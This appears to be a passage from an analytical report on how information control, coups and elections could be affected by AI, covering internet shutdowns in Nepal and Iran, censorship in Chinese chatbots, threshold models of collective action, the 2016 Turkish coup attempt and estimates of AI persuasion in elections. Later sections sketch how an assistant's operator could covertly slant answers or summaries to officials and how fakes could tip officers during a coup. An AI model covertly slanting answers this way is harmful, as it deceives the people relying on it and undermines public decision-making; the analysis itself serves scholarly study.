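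The protesters were angry about corruption as well as the ban, and Nepal's communications minister said they were using the ban as a pretext. The Wire's *From Social Media Ban to Total Collapse* (2025) treats the ban as the trigger but blames the collapse on institutions weakened by years of misgovernment. The ban probably turned existing anger into protest, and a stronger government might have survived it.

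When protests over economic hardship broke out on 28 December 2025, Iran's government at first only slowed internet connections and disrupted them locally. Iran's domestic network of websites and services stayed largely available for the next eleven days, according to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026). On 8 January, as the protests grew sharply, the government cut almost all connections. At 3:20 that afternoon, the number of IPv6 addresses (the newer type of internet address) that Iranian networks made reachable from abroad fell by 98.5%, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (2026).

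During the 2026 internet blackout, Iran's authorities also cut mobile data and phone calls across much of the country, and the blackout gave them cover for a deadly crackdown, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's internet blackout enters third week, filtered access flickers back* (2026). At the lowest point, only 3% of devices inside Iran responded to tests, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). The government then restored a short list of approved services, including some search engines, and kept the rest blocked. After 27 January, traffic was more stable but still about 40% below its earlier level, and the government was still in power.

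Nepal's government fell and Iran's survived, though both used deadly force against protesters, so force alone does not explain the difference. The timing and extent of the restrictions may have mattered more. Nepal's ban came before the mass protests and gave millions of people, including many with little interest in politics, the same grievance on the same day. It covered only about two dozen platforms, so people could still organise through other channels. Iran cut access when large crowds were already in the streets. The shutdown can't have added much to their anger, but it made it harder for them to coordinate or show anyone else what the security forces were doing.

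Iran also had experience with shutdowns. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from the outage-monitoring project IODA, compares those of 2019, 2022, 2025 and 2026 and finds the latest the most sophisticated and the most severe. The 2026 shutdown was also expensive, because businesses and government offices lost their connections too, and few governments could have kept it up for weeks.

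Two cases aren't enough to establish when shutdowns work. Governments usually cut access when they are already in trouble, so some would have fallen anyway, and Iran's might have survived without a blackout. The comparison suggests that a shutdown is most useful to a government whose forces are willing to shoot protesters and that mainly wants to hide what they do. A government that bans popular apps while it is weak, and before most people are angry enough to protest, runs a much greater risk.

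The Iranian authorities have since tried to make restrictions easier to sustain. Prakash (2026), in *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, sees the blackout as part of a long-term strategy of repression. The Jerusalem Post later reported that Iran's main mobile operator had taken down its sales page for "Internet Pro" packages, but the digital rights group Filterbaan said the policy was still "limited access for all, special access for some". Selling better access to businesses and favoured users would reduce the economic cost of a shutdown and protect the people whose complaints the government is most likely to hear.

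### Cheap reading of every message

In 2011, Chinese censors read posts by hand. King and colleagues report that individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors, and that the state had some 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. Websites could also block banned words automatically, but users easily got around this. To mock officials, who called for a "harmonious society", people wrote "river crab", which sounds almost like "harmonious" in Chinese. No software of the time could match a human reader, and King and colleagues thought even human readers would often disagree about whether a post might lead to a protest. They think this is why censors deleted everything about a sensitive event instead of judging each post separately.

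Language models are much better than keyword filters at understanding wordplay and context, and they cost far less than human reviewers. Suppose a country's users write a billion posts and messages a day, and a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) it reads. If each message takes 100 tokens, including its share of the instructions, reading all of them would cost about $10,000 a day. The same work would take about 174,000 people working eight hours a day and spending five seconds on each message.

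A censor could therefore check every post before it appeared, rather than within a day. It could also delete a call to gather in a particular square and leave ordinary complaints about the same event online. Fewer people would notice such a filter, so it would be less likely to provoke anger as Nepal's ban did. But the censor would need access to the text, and end-to-end encryption prevents this unless the censor gets into the sender's or recipient's phone. Staff would probably still matter. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI exposed in 2026 ran AI models on their own computers and still employed hundreds of people.

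### Chatbots that refuse or slant their answers

If people get their information from a chatbot, a censor can control the answers. In China, AI companies must register a service with the internet regulator before launching it to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Supervising a few hundred companies is easier than supervising everyone who writes online. If the regulator asked these companies to avoid a new subject, they could edit their system prompts the same day.

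These controls measurably affect language models' answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to nine models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the Western ones. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed for less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu argue that differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it. They wrote the questions in June 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

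A chatbot's refusal to answer questions about politicians is not always censorship. According to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about foreign ones, and two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when users wrote in Russian. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and some refusals happened only because the model did not recognise the politician.

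A better test of whether a refusal is censorship is to ask the same question about two countries. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) gives an example in which the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 refused a question that is sensitive in China but answered a similar one about France. If the model had refused because the question was dangerous, it should have refused both.

When an AI assistant refuses a question, users can see that the subject is sensitive, and some may look elsewhere. A short or inaccurate answer gives no such warning, so it probably works better for a censor. The students in Chen and Yang's study rarely looked for blocked news even when access was free, and people like them would probably accept their usual assistant's answers.

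Uncensored chatbots may also threaten a government less than uncensored television did in Peru. Someone who learns about a scandal from a chatbot learns it alone, without finding out whether her neighbours know. Such chatbots could inform millions of people without creating the common knowledge that brought Peruvians together against Fujimori.

### State media in the training data

China's influence extends to foreign chatbots, which describe its government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced this difference to the models' training text. They found material from China's state-coordinated media in publicly available training data, then ran experiments on how such text changes a model during training. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models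 can’t hallucinate*, reports that the commercial models in which they found the difference include GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom is only correlational, and other differences between these countries could explain part of it. Their evidence from China is stronger because they traced the material from the training data to the answers. They think the influence may be unintentional, since governments controlled their media for domestic reasons long before chatbots existed.

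Influencing AI models through the text they are trained on is too slow to help a government in a crisis. The government has to control most of the published text in its language for years, and the effect appears only when companies train new models on that text. But once the effect is in the models, the government needs no cooperation from the companies, and a shutdown or a new owner at home would not remove it. It also reaches people outside the country who ask the models questions in the same language, many of whom left partly to get away from the state's media.

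## Elite loyalty and public acquiescence

A government can survive even if most people want it gone, because officials and citizens decide what to do partly by guessing what others will do. An officer who despises the president may still obey him if he thinks the rest of the army will. People's behaviour can change within hours when their guesses change, even if their values stay the same.

### How a small difference can move a whole crowd

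In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each member of an imaginary crowd a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. In his main example, a riot, the risk of arrest falls as more people join, so someone with little to lose has a low threshold and a cautious person has a high one.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with the first person, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter expects newspapers to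 describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

Granovetter's general rule is that, at each step, the people who act are those whose thresholds are no higher than the number already acting. Real thresholds probably cluster around an average. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the rule predicts that about 4 will act while the rest keep waiting. If the standard deviation is 13, a few more people have low thresholds, and almost everyone ends up acting.

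A false report can have the same effect as a change in people's thresholds. Suppose everyone in the crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 hears that 10 people have joined, when only 4 have. Everyone with a threshold of 10 or less then joins, which makes the report true because 10 or 11 people have such thresholds. The number keeps growing until almost everyone has joined. A false report of 7 would bring in fewer than 7, and the movement would shrink back to about 4 if people could leave. The false number therefore has to be high enough to start the growth, but people only have to believe it until they act on it.

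The conversion chain leaves out this effect because it assumes each person chooses independently. Under that assumption, misleading twice as many people would have twice the effect. In a threshold model, misleading a few people may achieve nothing in one crowd and move almost everyone in another.

Granovetter did not test his model on real crowds, and real people follow thresholds less strictly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds some randomness, so that people sometimes join too early or hold back too long. In the less random of its two main versions, someone with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of joining at each step when only one other person has joined, so the riot that stopped at one person would probably continue. The added randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model, which makes it less likely that one well-placed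 lie could decide an outcome. But randomness can also start a movement that nobody is willing to begin, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help explain surprises like the Arab Spring.

### Hidden preferences and common knowledge

People find it harder to guess what others will do when everyone hides their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public that differs from what one privately believes. Macy and Evtushenko list it among the explanations scholars have offered for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised so many people.

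Suppose 70% of a ministry's officials privately oppose the minister, but each of them thinks only 20% do. If they all learned the true figure, many might refuse an order they would have carried out the day before, though nobody's opinion of the minister had changed. A ruler in this position needs to keep people from learning how many others agree with them, which may be easier than making them loyal.

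Even the true figure may not be enough if each official learns it alone, because officials also have to know that the others know it. Nepal's social media ban probably created this kind of common knowledge by accident, since everyone who lost the apps knew that millions of others had too.

Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015) argue in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* that citizens' willingness to strike or protest depends on whether they believe others will do the same, and they examine how a government's publication of economic data changes those beliefs. *Conflict, Information, and Regime-Change* presents a model in which a freer flow of information helps a government's opponents to coordinate but also lets the government find out what people are unhappy about. In this model, a free press is more likely to stabilise a government that can respond quickly with well-targeted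 policies.

### When more information helps a regime

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) models a regime that tries to look stronger than it is to a large number of citizens. The regime knows how big an uprising it could withstand, but citizens see only imperfect signals of this, such as news reports or the behaviour of the police. The regime can pay for propaganda that biases these signals in its favour. Each citizen then decides whether to join an uprising, which succeeds only if enough people take part.

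Citizens know that the regime may be exaggerating its strength, and they allow for it. They can't correct for it completely, because a weak regime that exaggerates a lot may look the same as a stronger one that exaggerates less. The model has a single equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody would gain by abandoning alone. In it, citizens join if the regime looks weak enough, and the regime falls if its true strength is too low.

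More precise signals about a regime's strength can make it harder to overthrow. Suppose citizens join an uprising if the regime looks weaker than 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Its true strength is 45, but propaganda adds 10 points to every signal citizens receive. If the signals are vague, with a standard deviation of 20, propaganda cuts the share of citizens who join from 60% to 40%. If they are precise, with a standard deviation of 2, it cuts the share from 99% to under 1%, because nearly all the signals are close to the false value of 55. This example shows only why precision can help a regime that uses propaganda, since citizens in Edmond's model would also adjust their cut-off.

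Extra information sources make a regime easier to overthrow if it has to pay to manipulate each one, because its costs rise with the number of sources. Peru's spy chief faced this problem when he had to bribe the owner of every popular television channel. Edmond finds an exception when information control has strong economies of scale, so that a regime can distort many sources for little more than the cost of distorting one.

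AI assistants could make it harder or easier for a regime to control information. If competing companies ran them from countries with different governments, the regime would have to influence them one by one. But a single regulator with power over every assistant in a country could, with one instruction, change what they all tell people about a protest. Citizens might then be worse off than with a few unreliable newspapers, because the assistants would give them clear, consistent and false answers.

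Edmond's result comes from a model, and there is little evidence to check it against. Talgatova (2026) concludes in a review, *Information Control in Autocracies*, that scholars still have no definitive understanding of information control's long-term effects on public opinion or regime stability.

### Coups as contests over expectations

Coups depend on expectations even more directly than uprisings do. Singh's *Seizing power* analyses 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, not a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. In such a game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

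An officer who picks the losing side may lose his career or his life, and few officers want to fight other soldiers, so most would rather join whichever side is going to win. The plotters therefore try to convince them that the rest of the army has already joined. Singh calls this "making a fact" in *Seizing Power*, according to a review by Sutton (2016). If enough officers believe the claim, it becomes true, as the false report did in the example of the crowd.

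This is why plotters so often seize the main television or radio stations. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh says they usually also shut down the other stations and announce that they have already won. It helps if a well-known general makes the announcement, because people assume he would not take the risk unless he expected to win. A government can use broadcasts in the same way. In 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it.

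Public opinion may matter less than people expect. The Good Authority reviewer once argued that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed an overwhelming majority of citizens rejected military rule. After Singh replied to the article, the reviewer accepted that polls taken before a coup are a poor guide to how people will respond to it.

Singh's statistics support his theory less strongly than his case studies do. Sutton notes that the statistics rely on two patterns, that senior officers succeed more often and that past coups predict the results of later ones. Senior officers are more believable when they claim to control the army, but they also command more troops, so the first pattern would exist even if coups were battles. Capozza's *When Coups Win* offers some evidence against the view that coups are battles, since coups succeed most often when the plotters have the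 least firepower. Capozza also warns that plotters choose when to move, so the success rate of coups reflects the risks they will accept more than how vulnerable governments are.

Controlling the broadcasters has not always been enough for a coup to succeed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points to an attempted coup in Ghana in 1967, in which the plotters controlled the news and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed although all the top commanders supported it. Singh argues that the message must also be convincing, and he blames a garbled message for the failure of Hugo Chávez's widely supported coup attempt in Venezuela. This defence is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any failed coup will have had some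 fault in its message. A government's popularity or the loyalty of its officers may also decide whether people believe the broadcast.

### Two and a half hours in Turkey

In July 2016, Turkish officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan but failed to silence him in time. The table gives local times for the night of 15 July and the following day. The times come from *Turkey: How the Coup Failed* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017), the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, Small Wars Journal and the state-run Anadolu Agency.

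| Time | Hours after the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 p.m. | 0 | Jets fly over Ankara, and tanks block the bridges in Istanbul |
| 11:02 p.m. | 1 | Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım calls the Turkish channel NTV and denounces an illegal action |
| 11:25 p.m. | 1.4 | A statement announces that a "Peace at Home Council" controls the country |
| 12:24 a.m. | 2.4 | Erdoğan appears by video call on CNN Türk and asks people to take to the streets |
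| 8:02 p.m. | 22 | The government's forces have put down the attempt |

The plotters seized the state broadcaster, TRT, and forced a presenter to announce that the army had taken over. But no leader appeared or gave a name, and Singh told On the Media that the anonymous statement lacked credibility. The prime minister had also denounced the coup more than 20 minutes before the plotters claimed to control the country, which meant that many people heard the government's account first.

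The plotters of Turkey's failed 2016 coup knew that private television was a danger. Their WhatsApp messages begin at about 9:15 p.m. in Bellingcat's *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016). At around midnight one plotter warned that "Privately owned TV stations must be silenced", according to Techdirt's *This Is What It Was Like To Take Part In The Failed Turkish Coup*. Soldiers raided CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken. The group included two brigadiers and eleven colonels but covered mainly land forces in Istanbul and Sakarya, according to the Bellingcat article on the European Press Prize website. Other plotters may therefore have discussed television elsewhere.

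The video call probably had such an effect partly because it aired on CNN Türk, which belonged to a media group that Erdoğan's party had often attacked. Esen and Gumuscu argue that the channel's decision to give him airtime made his secular opponents much less likely to support the coup. Ali Turksen, a former Turkish colonel, told Middle East Eye that the call was the catalyst for the resistance.

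But the resistance began before the call. The head of the ruling party's office in Mamak, a district of Ankara, said that local officials met within 15 minutes of the first news. Within half an hour they had contacted 105,000 party members by text message and social media. Thousands of people then blocked the gates of the local army base, and its tanks never got out. In a survey in Istanbul eleven days later, 83% of those who had gone out before the call had voted for Erdoğan's party at the last election, compared with 90% of those who went out after it. The call therefore doesn't seem to have brought many opposition voters onto the streets, though it may have helped keep them from backing the plotters.

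The government also had resources that the plotters could not match in a few hours. Officials told imams in more than 86,000 mosques to recite a prayer against the coup, many of them over loudspeakers. Istanbul's local authorities alone used some 6,000 trucks and earthmovers as barricades. Most of the plotters were colonels and brigadier generals, and the top commanders refused to join them. Erdoğan might have survived even without the video call, and the call might not have stopped a better-led coup.

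Who organised the attempt is still in dispute, and some writers have suggested it was a pretext for Erdoğan to gain more power. Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that a genuine coup attempt can still serve as a pretext. Either way, the night is good evidence that a president can lose the state broadcaster and still reach the country through a rival channel.

A ruler who fears a coup may benefit from media that he does not control. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* describes a model in which well-informed citizens may protest against a ruler, but may also protest to bring him back after a palace coup. Someone who wants to seize power with AI would face a similar choice. Silencing every independent channel would prevent opponents from coordinating, but it would also leave him without a channel that citizens trust if his own officers turned on him.

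### Faked orders and simulated majorities

AI could make it easier to imitate a leader during the hours when officers are choosing sides. People have already tried this on a small scale. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. He replied with a genuine video the same day, and the fake seems to have fooled few people. In July 2025, the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, apparently without success.

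A fake video could have a better chance during a coup than the one of Zelensky had. Zelensky was free to respond, his government had warned the public about such videos, and Ukrainians expected Russia to lie. On the night of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, rumours spread on Twitter that Erdoğan was on a plane over Germany asking for asylum. A convincing video of him resigning, released before he appeared on CNN Türk, might have persuaded some officers to join the plotters. This is conjecture, and his live appearance an hour later might still have undone the damage.

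An impostor could also fake support from people below the leader. Suppose 50 colonels are waiting to see what the others do, and several receive messages, apparently from colleagues, saying that three nearby units have joined. The fake colleagues would have to make this false count believable until some real officers moved, but they would not have to persuade anyone about the president. An AI swarm could do the same in public by posting videos and eyewitness reports that appear to come from many towns. Researchers have not yet shown that a swarm can create this impression among real officers or crowds.

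The same method could keep people at home. If a platform's owner hid posts about the first protests and promoted pictures of quiet streets, a citizen willing to join a protest of 1,000 people might never learn that one was happening. This may be easier than starting a cascade, because the owner only has to delay people noticing each other. It would work less well in a dense city, where people can see and hear the crowds.

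### Tailored approaches to a few hundred people

AI could help an actor study and approach the officials who matter most. It could read years of speeches, court rulings or leaked emails to find out who resents the ruler, who is in debt and whom each person trusts. The experiments on personalised messages found almost no benefit, but they are weak evidence about this use, because a general's decision may depend on what he is afraid of losing, which does not come up in a ten-minute conversation about tax policy.

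But AI's greatest advantage is scale, and scale matters least when there are only a few hundred targets. An intelligence service could already assign an analyst to each. AI would add more for a small group without such a service.

It would also help such a group stay secret. Good Authority's *Tweeting Turkey or how social media may have fundamentally changed the future of coups* explains that plots have to start small, because the government will probably discover a plot that too many people know about. If software does the work of 50 analysts, 50 fewer people could reveal the plot. The plotters would still have to trust the company that runs the software, unless they ran a model on their own computers.

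### Assistants that officials rely on

An official may pay more attention to an assistant she uses every day than to a stranger's message. In a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, data specialists usually followed an AI agent's hidden preferences. This is one of the few experiments on professionals doing their own kind of work. Direct experiments on officers, judges or ministers are scarce, partly because they rarely volunteer for studies.

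Although nobody has documented a case, the operator of an AI assistant could influence officials in a crisis by slanting its answers to factual questions, such as who is lawfully in charge, whether an order is genuine or what other ministries are doing. Thousands of officials could get the same false account within minutes. Each of them might also expect colleagues to be asking the same assistant, which would bring the account closer to common knowledge than a private message from a stranger would.

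The slant would also be hard to spot at the time. An assistant that summarises reports for a minister could begin with the units that had declared for the plotters and omit those that had not. Each line might be true, and the minister would find the omission only by checking the original reports, which she uses the summary to avoid reading.

A war game could test some of this. Researchers could ask military officers or retired officials to respond to a simulated coup, give some of them an AI assistant with a hidden slant, and record which side they support and how often they check its claims against other sources. Because the stakes would be much lower than in a real coup, the study would be better at comparing methods than at predicting how many officers would defect.

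### Why elites are hard to fool

Senior officials can check orders through private channels. A colonel who gets a surprising order can phone a commander whose voice he knows, ask about something only that person would remember, or send someone to the headquarters. The plotters of the 2016 Turkish coup attempt relied on a chat group of fellow officers. Chains of command also have procedures for confirming orders, and a fake message that ignores them will look suspicious.

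These checks are weakest during a coup. The plotters in Turkey held the chief of the general staff, General Hulusi Akar, captive at an air base, so officers who wanted his confirmation would have struggled to get it, and they had little time. Capozza's model also suggests a reason for officers to act before they have better information. The winners purge the losers, so an undecided officer may want to join the likely winner early enough to get credit for it. A fake that would normally fail might therefore work for an hour during a coup.

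Officials also have much more at stake than survey participants. A judge who has spent 20 years building a career under one government is unlikely to abandon that government because of a clever argument, and an officer with relatives in the opposing unit will be reluctant to fire on it. These interests limit the effect of persuasion, but they limit the effect of false reports about who is winning much less, because an ambitious officer who believes such a report may change sides to protect his career.

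Exposure is a more serious danger for anyone who uses fakes. If a brigade that supposedly joined the coup appears on television to deny it, other officers will doubt everything else the plotters have said. They may also conclude that the plotters have few real brigades if they had to invent one. Each officer who leaves can then encourage others to follow. A plotter would therefore want to use a fake late and briefly, when real support is already close to the tipping point.

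Widespread fakery also makes genuine messages less useful. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon briefly seized the state radio station, a week after President Ali Bongo, who was recovering abroad from a stroke, had released a New Year video. The soldiers said the speech had strengthened their doubts about his ability to govern. Some of his opponents had suggested the video was a deepfake, but analysts found no proof of this. In future, a real president on a video call, or a real general announcing a coup, may have trouble proving that he is genuine. A live interview with a familiar journalist, as on CNN Türk, would then be even more useful to either side.

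These obstacles are smaller for someone who already holds office. A president who wants to cancel an election can issue orders through official channels, and officers who check them will find them genuine. He needs officials to believe that their colleagues will obey, and he may already control the agencies and assistants that tell them so. Fakes are more useful to outsiders, who must quickly convince people that they have authority they lack.

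## Whether an election can be moved within months

An election gives a persuader more time than a coup does, because months may pass between the first message and the vote. It also sets a clear target, which is to change enough votes to overturn the expected margin. We can therefore put numbers into the conversion chain and compare the resulting number of changed votes with the margins of real elections.

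### A worked example

This section uses an invented state in which 5 million people vote and two candidates, A and B, are heading for an exact tie. But most of the rates below come from the campaigns and experiments of 2024 to 2026.

Suppose A's campaign uses a chatbot to text all 5 million voters. If 1.7% reply, as in the campaign that CBS News described, 85,000 people answer. If 10% to 20% of those stay engaged for an hour or more, that is 8,500 to 17,000 people. I assume the conversation raises their support for A by 10 percentage points, which is typical of survey experiments on policies. A then gains 850 to 1,700 votes. If the messages go out five weeks before the vote and the effect fades as it did in the experiment on college tuition, about 320 to 650 of those votes remain.

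Now suppose that the company behind an AI assistant favours A, and that half of the voters use its product. This is generous, because only about half of American adults use any chatbot. In the eight-week covert-steering experiment, opinions on one economic policy moved by 1 point. If the same steering moves votes by 1 point, A gains 25,000 votes. The 1 point already allows for low engagement, and no adjustment for decay is needed if the steering continues until election day.

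Each vote that switches from B to A moves the margin by two, because B loses a vote and A gains one. With 25,000 switches, A wins by 2,525,000 to 2,475,000, a lead of 50,000 votes, or 1% of the votes cast. If the assistant instead brought out 25,000 supporters of A who would otherwise have stayed at home, the lead would be only 25,000.

### From a policy to a candidate

The 1-point estimate comes from a question about a policy, but voters hold firmer views on well-known politicians. In the 2024 American experiment by Lin and colleagues, two bots left a gap of 3.1 points in voting intentions, so each moved them by about 1.5 points. The overt conversation in the eight-week experiment moved answers about the policy by 21 points, roughly 14 times as much. If covert steering weakens in the same proportion when the subject is a presidential candidate, a rough adjustment reduces the gain of 25,000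 votes to about 1,800. The same adjustment with the Canadian results, where the gap was 8 to 10 points, gives about 5,400.

| Method | Calculation | Votes switched to A | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot, only long conversations count | 5 million × 1.7% × 10–20% × 10% | 850–1,700 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Text chatbot, every reply counts as a conversation | 5 million × 1.7% × 10% | 8,500 | 0.34 |
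| Covert steering, as strong as on a policy | 5 million × 50% × 1% | 25,000 | 1.0 |
| Covert steering, adjusted to the Canadian results | 25,000 × 4.5 ÷ 21 | about 5,400 | 0.2 |
| Covert steering, adjusted to the Harris–Trump results | 25,000 × 1.55 ÷ 21 | about 1,800 | 0.07 |

The adjustment is crude because the studies used different models, subjects and volunteers. It may also understate the effect. An operator could slant answers about the economy, crime and the candidates' records at once, and people probably ask more about candidates as election day approaches. But the experiment did not rule out that the true effect is zero rather than 1 point.

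Rivals reduce these totals. If a second assistant, used by a fifth of the voters, steers for B with the same strength, it moves 10,000 votes back and A's gain falls from 25,000 to 15,000. B's campaign can also copy the text chatbot within days, and the two chatbots would then roughly cancel out. It cannot copy the steering unless a company with a large audience agrees to help. A's whole gain would also disappear if users learned of the slant and one in a hundred of them switched to B in anger.

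### How close real elections are

Georgia's 2020 presidential election is a good match for the invented state, because about 5 million people voted. Joe Biden won by 11,779 votes. In Michigan in 2016, Trump won by 10,704 votes out of about 4.8 million. Covert steering that switched 25,000 votes would have reversed either result. The estimate based on the Canadian results is about equal to Michigan's margin and slightly below Georgia's, and the lowest estimate is too small to have changed either result. A text chatbot that persuaded a thousand people could have reversed only a result as close as Florida's in 2000, when the margin was 537 votes.

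Such margins are rare. Four years after Biden's narrow win, Trump carried Georgia by about 115,000 votes, more than twice the largest change in the table. The 2026 Iowa Senate race looked tied in the final polls, but the Democrat won by 4.1 points. In the invented state, a margin that size would be 205,000 votes, and more than 100,000 voters would have to switch sides to reverse it.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

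Kalla and Broockman pooled field experiments and found that ordinary campaign contact had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Later experiments with adverts found small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 adverts to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advert changed how people rated a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote could be due to chance.

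If 3 million people in the invented state watched such an advert and it moved 0.7% of them, A would gain 21,000 votes, almost as many as in the most favourable case of covert steering. But the volunteers saw the advert in a survey and answered questions about it soon afterwards, and the opposing campaign would be running its own adverts. Covert steering has no larger an effect per person than an ordinary advert, so its main attraction is that it draws no direct reply.

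A later field experiment tested adverts in their normal setting. In 2020 a progressive group spent $8.9 million over eight months on online adverts against Trump, aimed at about 2 million voters in five closely contested states, and withheld them from a randomly chosen control group. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) checked the official records of who voted. The adverts had no detectable effect on overall turnout. They seem to have raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Because the records do not show how people voted, the study could not measure whether the adverts changed anyone's mind.

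### AI-made adverts in the 2026 midterms

The American midterms of November 2026 were the first national elections with heavy spending on AI-made adverts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that researchers had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. By 11 October 2026 they had found 220 AI-made adverts, on which campaigns and their allies had spent more than $137 million. The final total was at least $187 million, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Tadepalli puts the Republican share of the spending at about 90%.

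The true figure is certainly higher. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified AI adverts by looking for disclaimers, news reports and images that its own staff recognised as artificial (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and by September 69% of the adverts the project had identified carried none.

The label also covers both adverts that use AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and adverts that imitate an opponent, Rogelberg reports. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an advert in which an artificial version of his Democratic rival, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. Before the vote, political strategists and experts told reporters that such adverts seemed to work, according to The Express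 Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. But only 15% of campaign consultants said that generating creative content had been a valuable use of AI, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

Democrats took the House and won at least 54 Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026). *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) counts Talarico among the candidates most often imitated in deepfakes. He won by 12.1 points. After their party's defeat, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in adverts.

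### What the result says about AI persuasion

Tadepalli infers that AI did not move voters. If AI-made messages had changed minds, he argues, the party that ran most of them should have gained late in the campaign, and polls would have missed part of that gain. Republicans ran most of them, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This test can't detect persuasion that happened before the polls were taken, because a poll in late October already includes anyone whom an advert persuaded in September. By 11 October, before most of the polls in the final averages, researchers had already counted $137 million of the $187 million they eventually found. Even if those earlier adverts had worked well, they would not have caused the Republicans to beat their polls.

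According to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, final polls had Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, which they were on course to win by about 14. But among people in his own September and October polls who said they would definitely vote, Democrats already led by 15.2 points, so opinion seems to have changed little in the last weeks. Morris blames most of the polling error on pollsters' turnout models, especially those that relied heavily on past voting. He acknowledges that his check would miss some kinds of non-response, such as Trump voters who switched to the Democrats and stopped answering surveys.

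Pollsters may also have overcorrected for earlier mistakes. After underestimating Trump in three presidential elections, many began adjusting their samples to match how people had voted in the previous election (Rothschild 2026, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*). That adjustment would understate Democratic support if many Trump voters stayed home. Polls had also undercounted Democrats in New Jersey's 2025 election, according to RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*.

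Comparing states gives another reason not to read the polling error as a measure of advertising. The table combines Stevenson's early results for five Senate races with the Democratic share of all ad spending in the second half of October, from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

| Senate race | Pro-Democratic share of advertising money | Final polling average | Result | Polling error |
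|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 33% | Democrat +2.6 | Democrat +12.1 | 9.5 |
| South Carolina | 50% | Republican +2.6 | Democrat +4.4 | 7.0 |
| Iowa | 59% | Tied | Democrat +4.1 | 4.1 |
| North Carolina | 84% | Democrat +11.0 | Democrat +19.6 | 8.6 |
| Georgia | 93% | Democrat +8.6 | Democrat +18.0 | 9.4 |

The polling error was about the same in Texas, where Republicans paid for two-thirds of the advertising, as in Georgia, where they paid for very little. Five races are too few for a firm conclusion, and the spending figures include every kind of advert. Still, the error does not seem to have depended on who bought the adverts.

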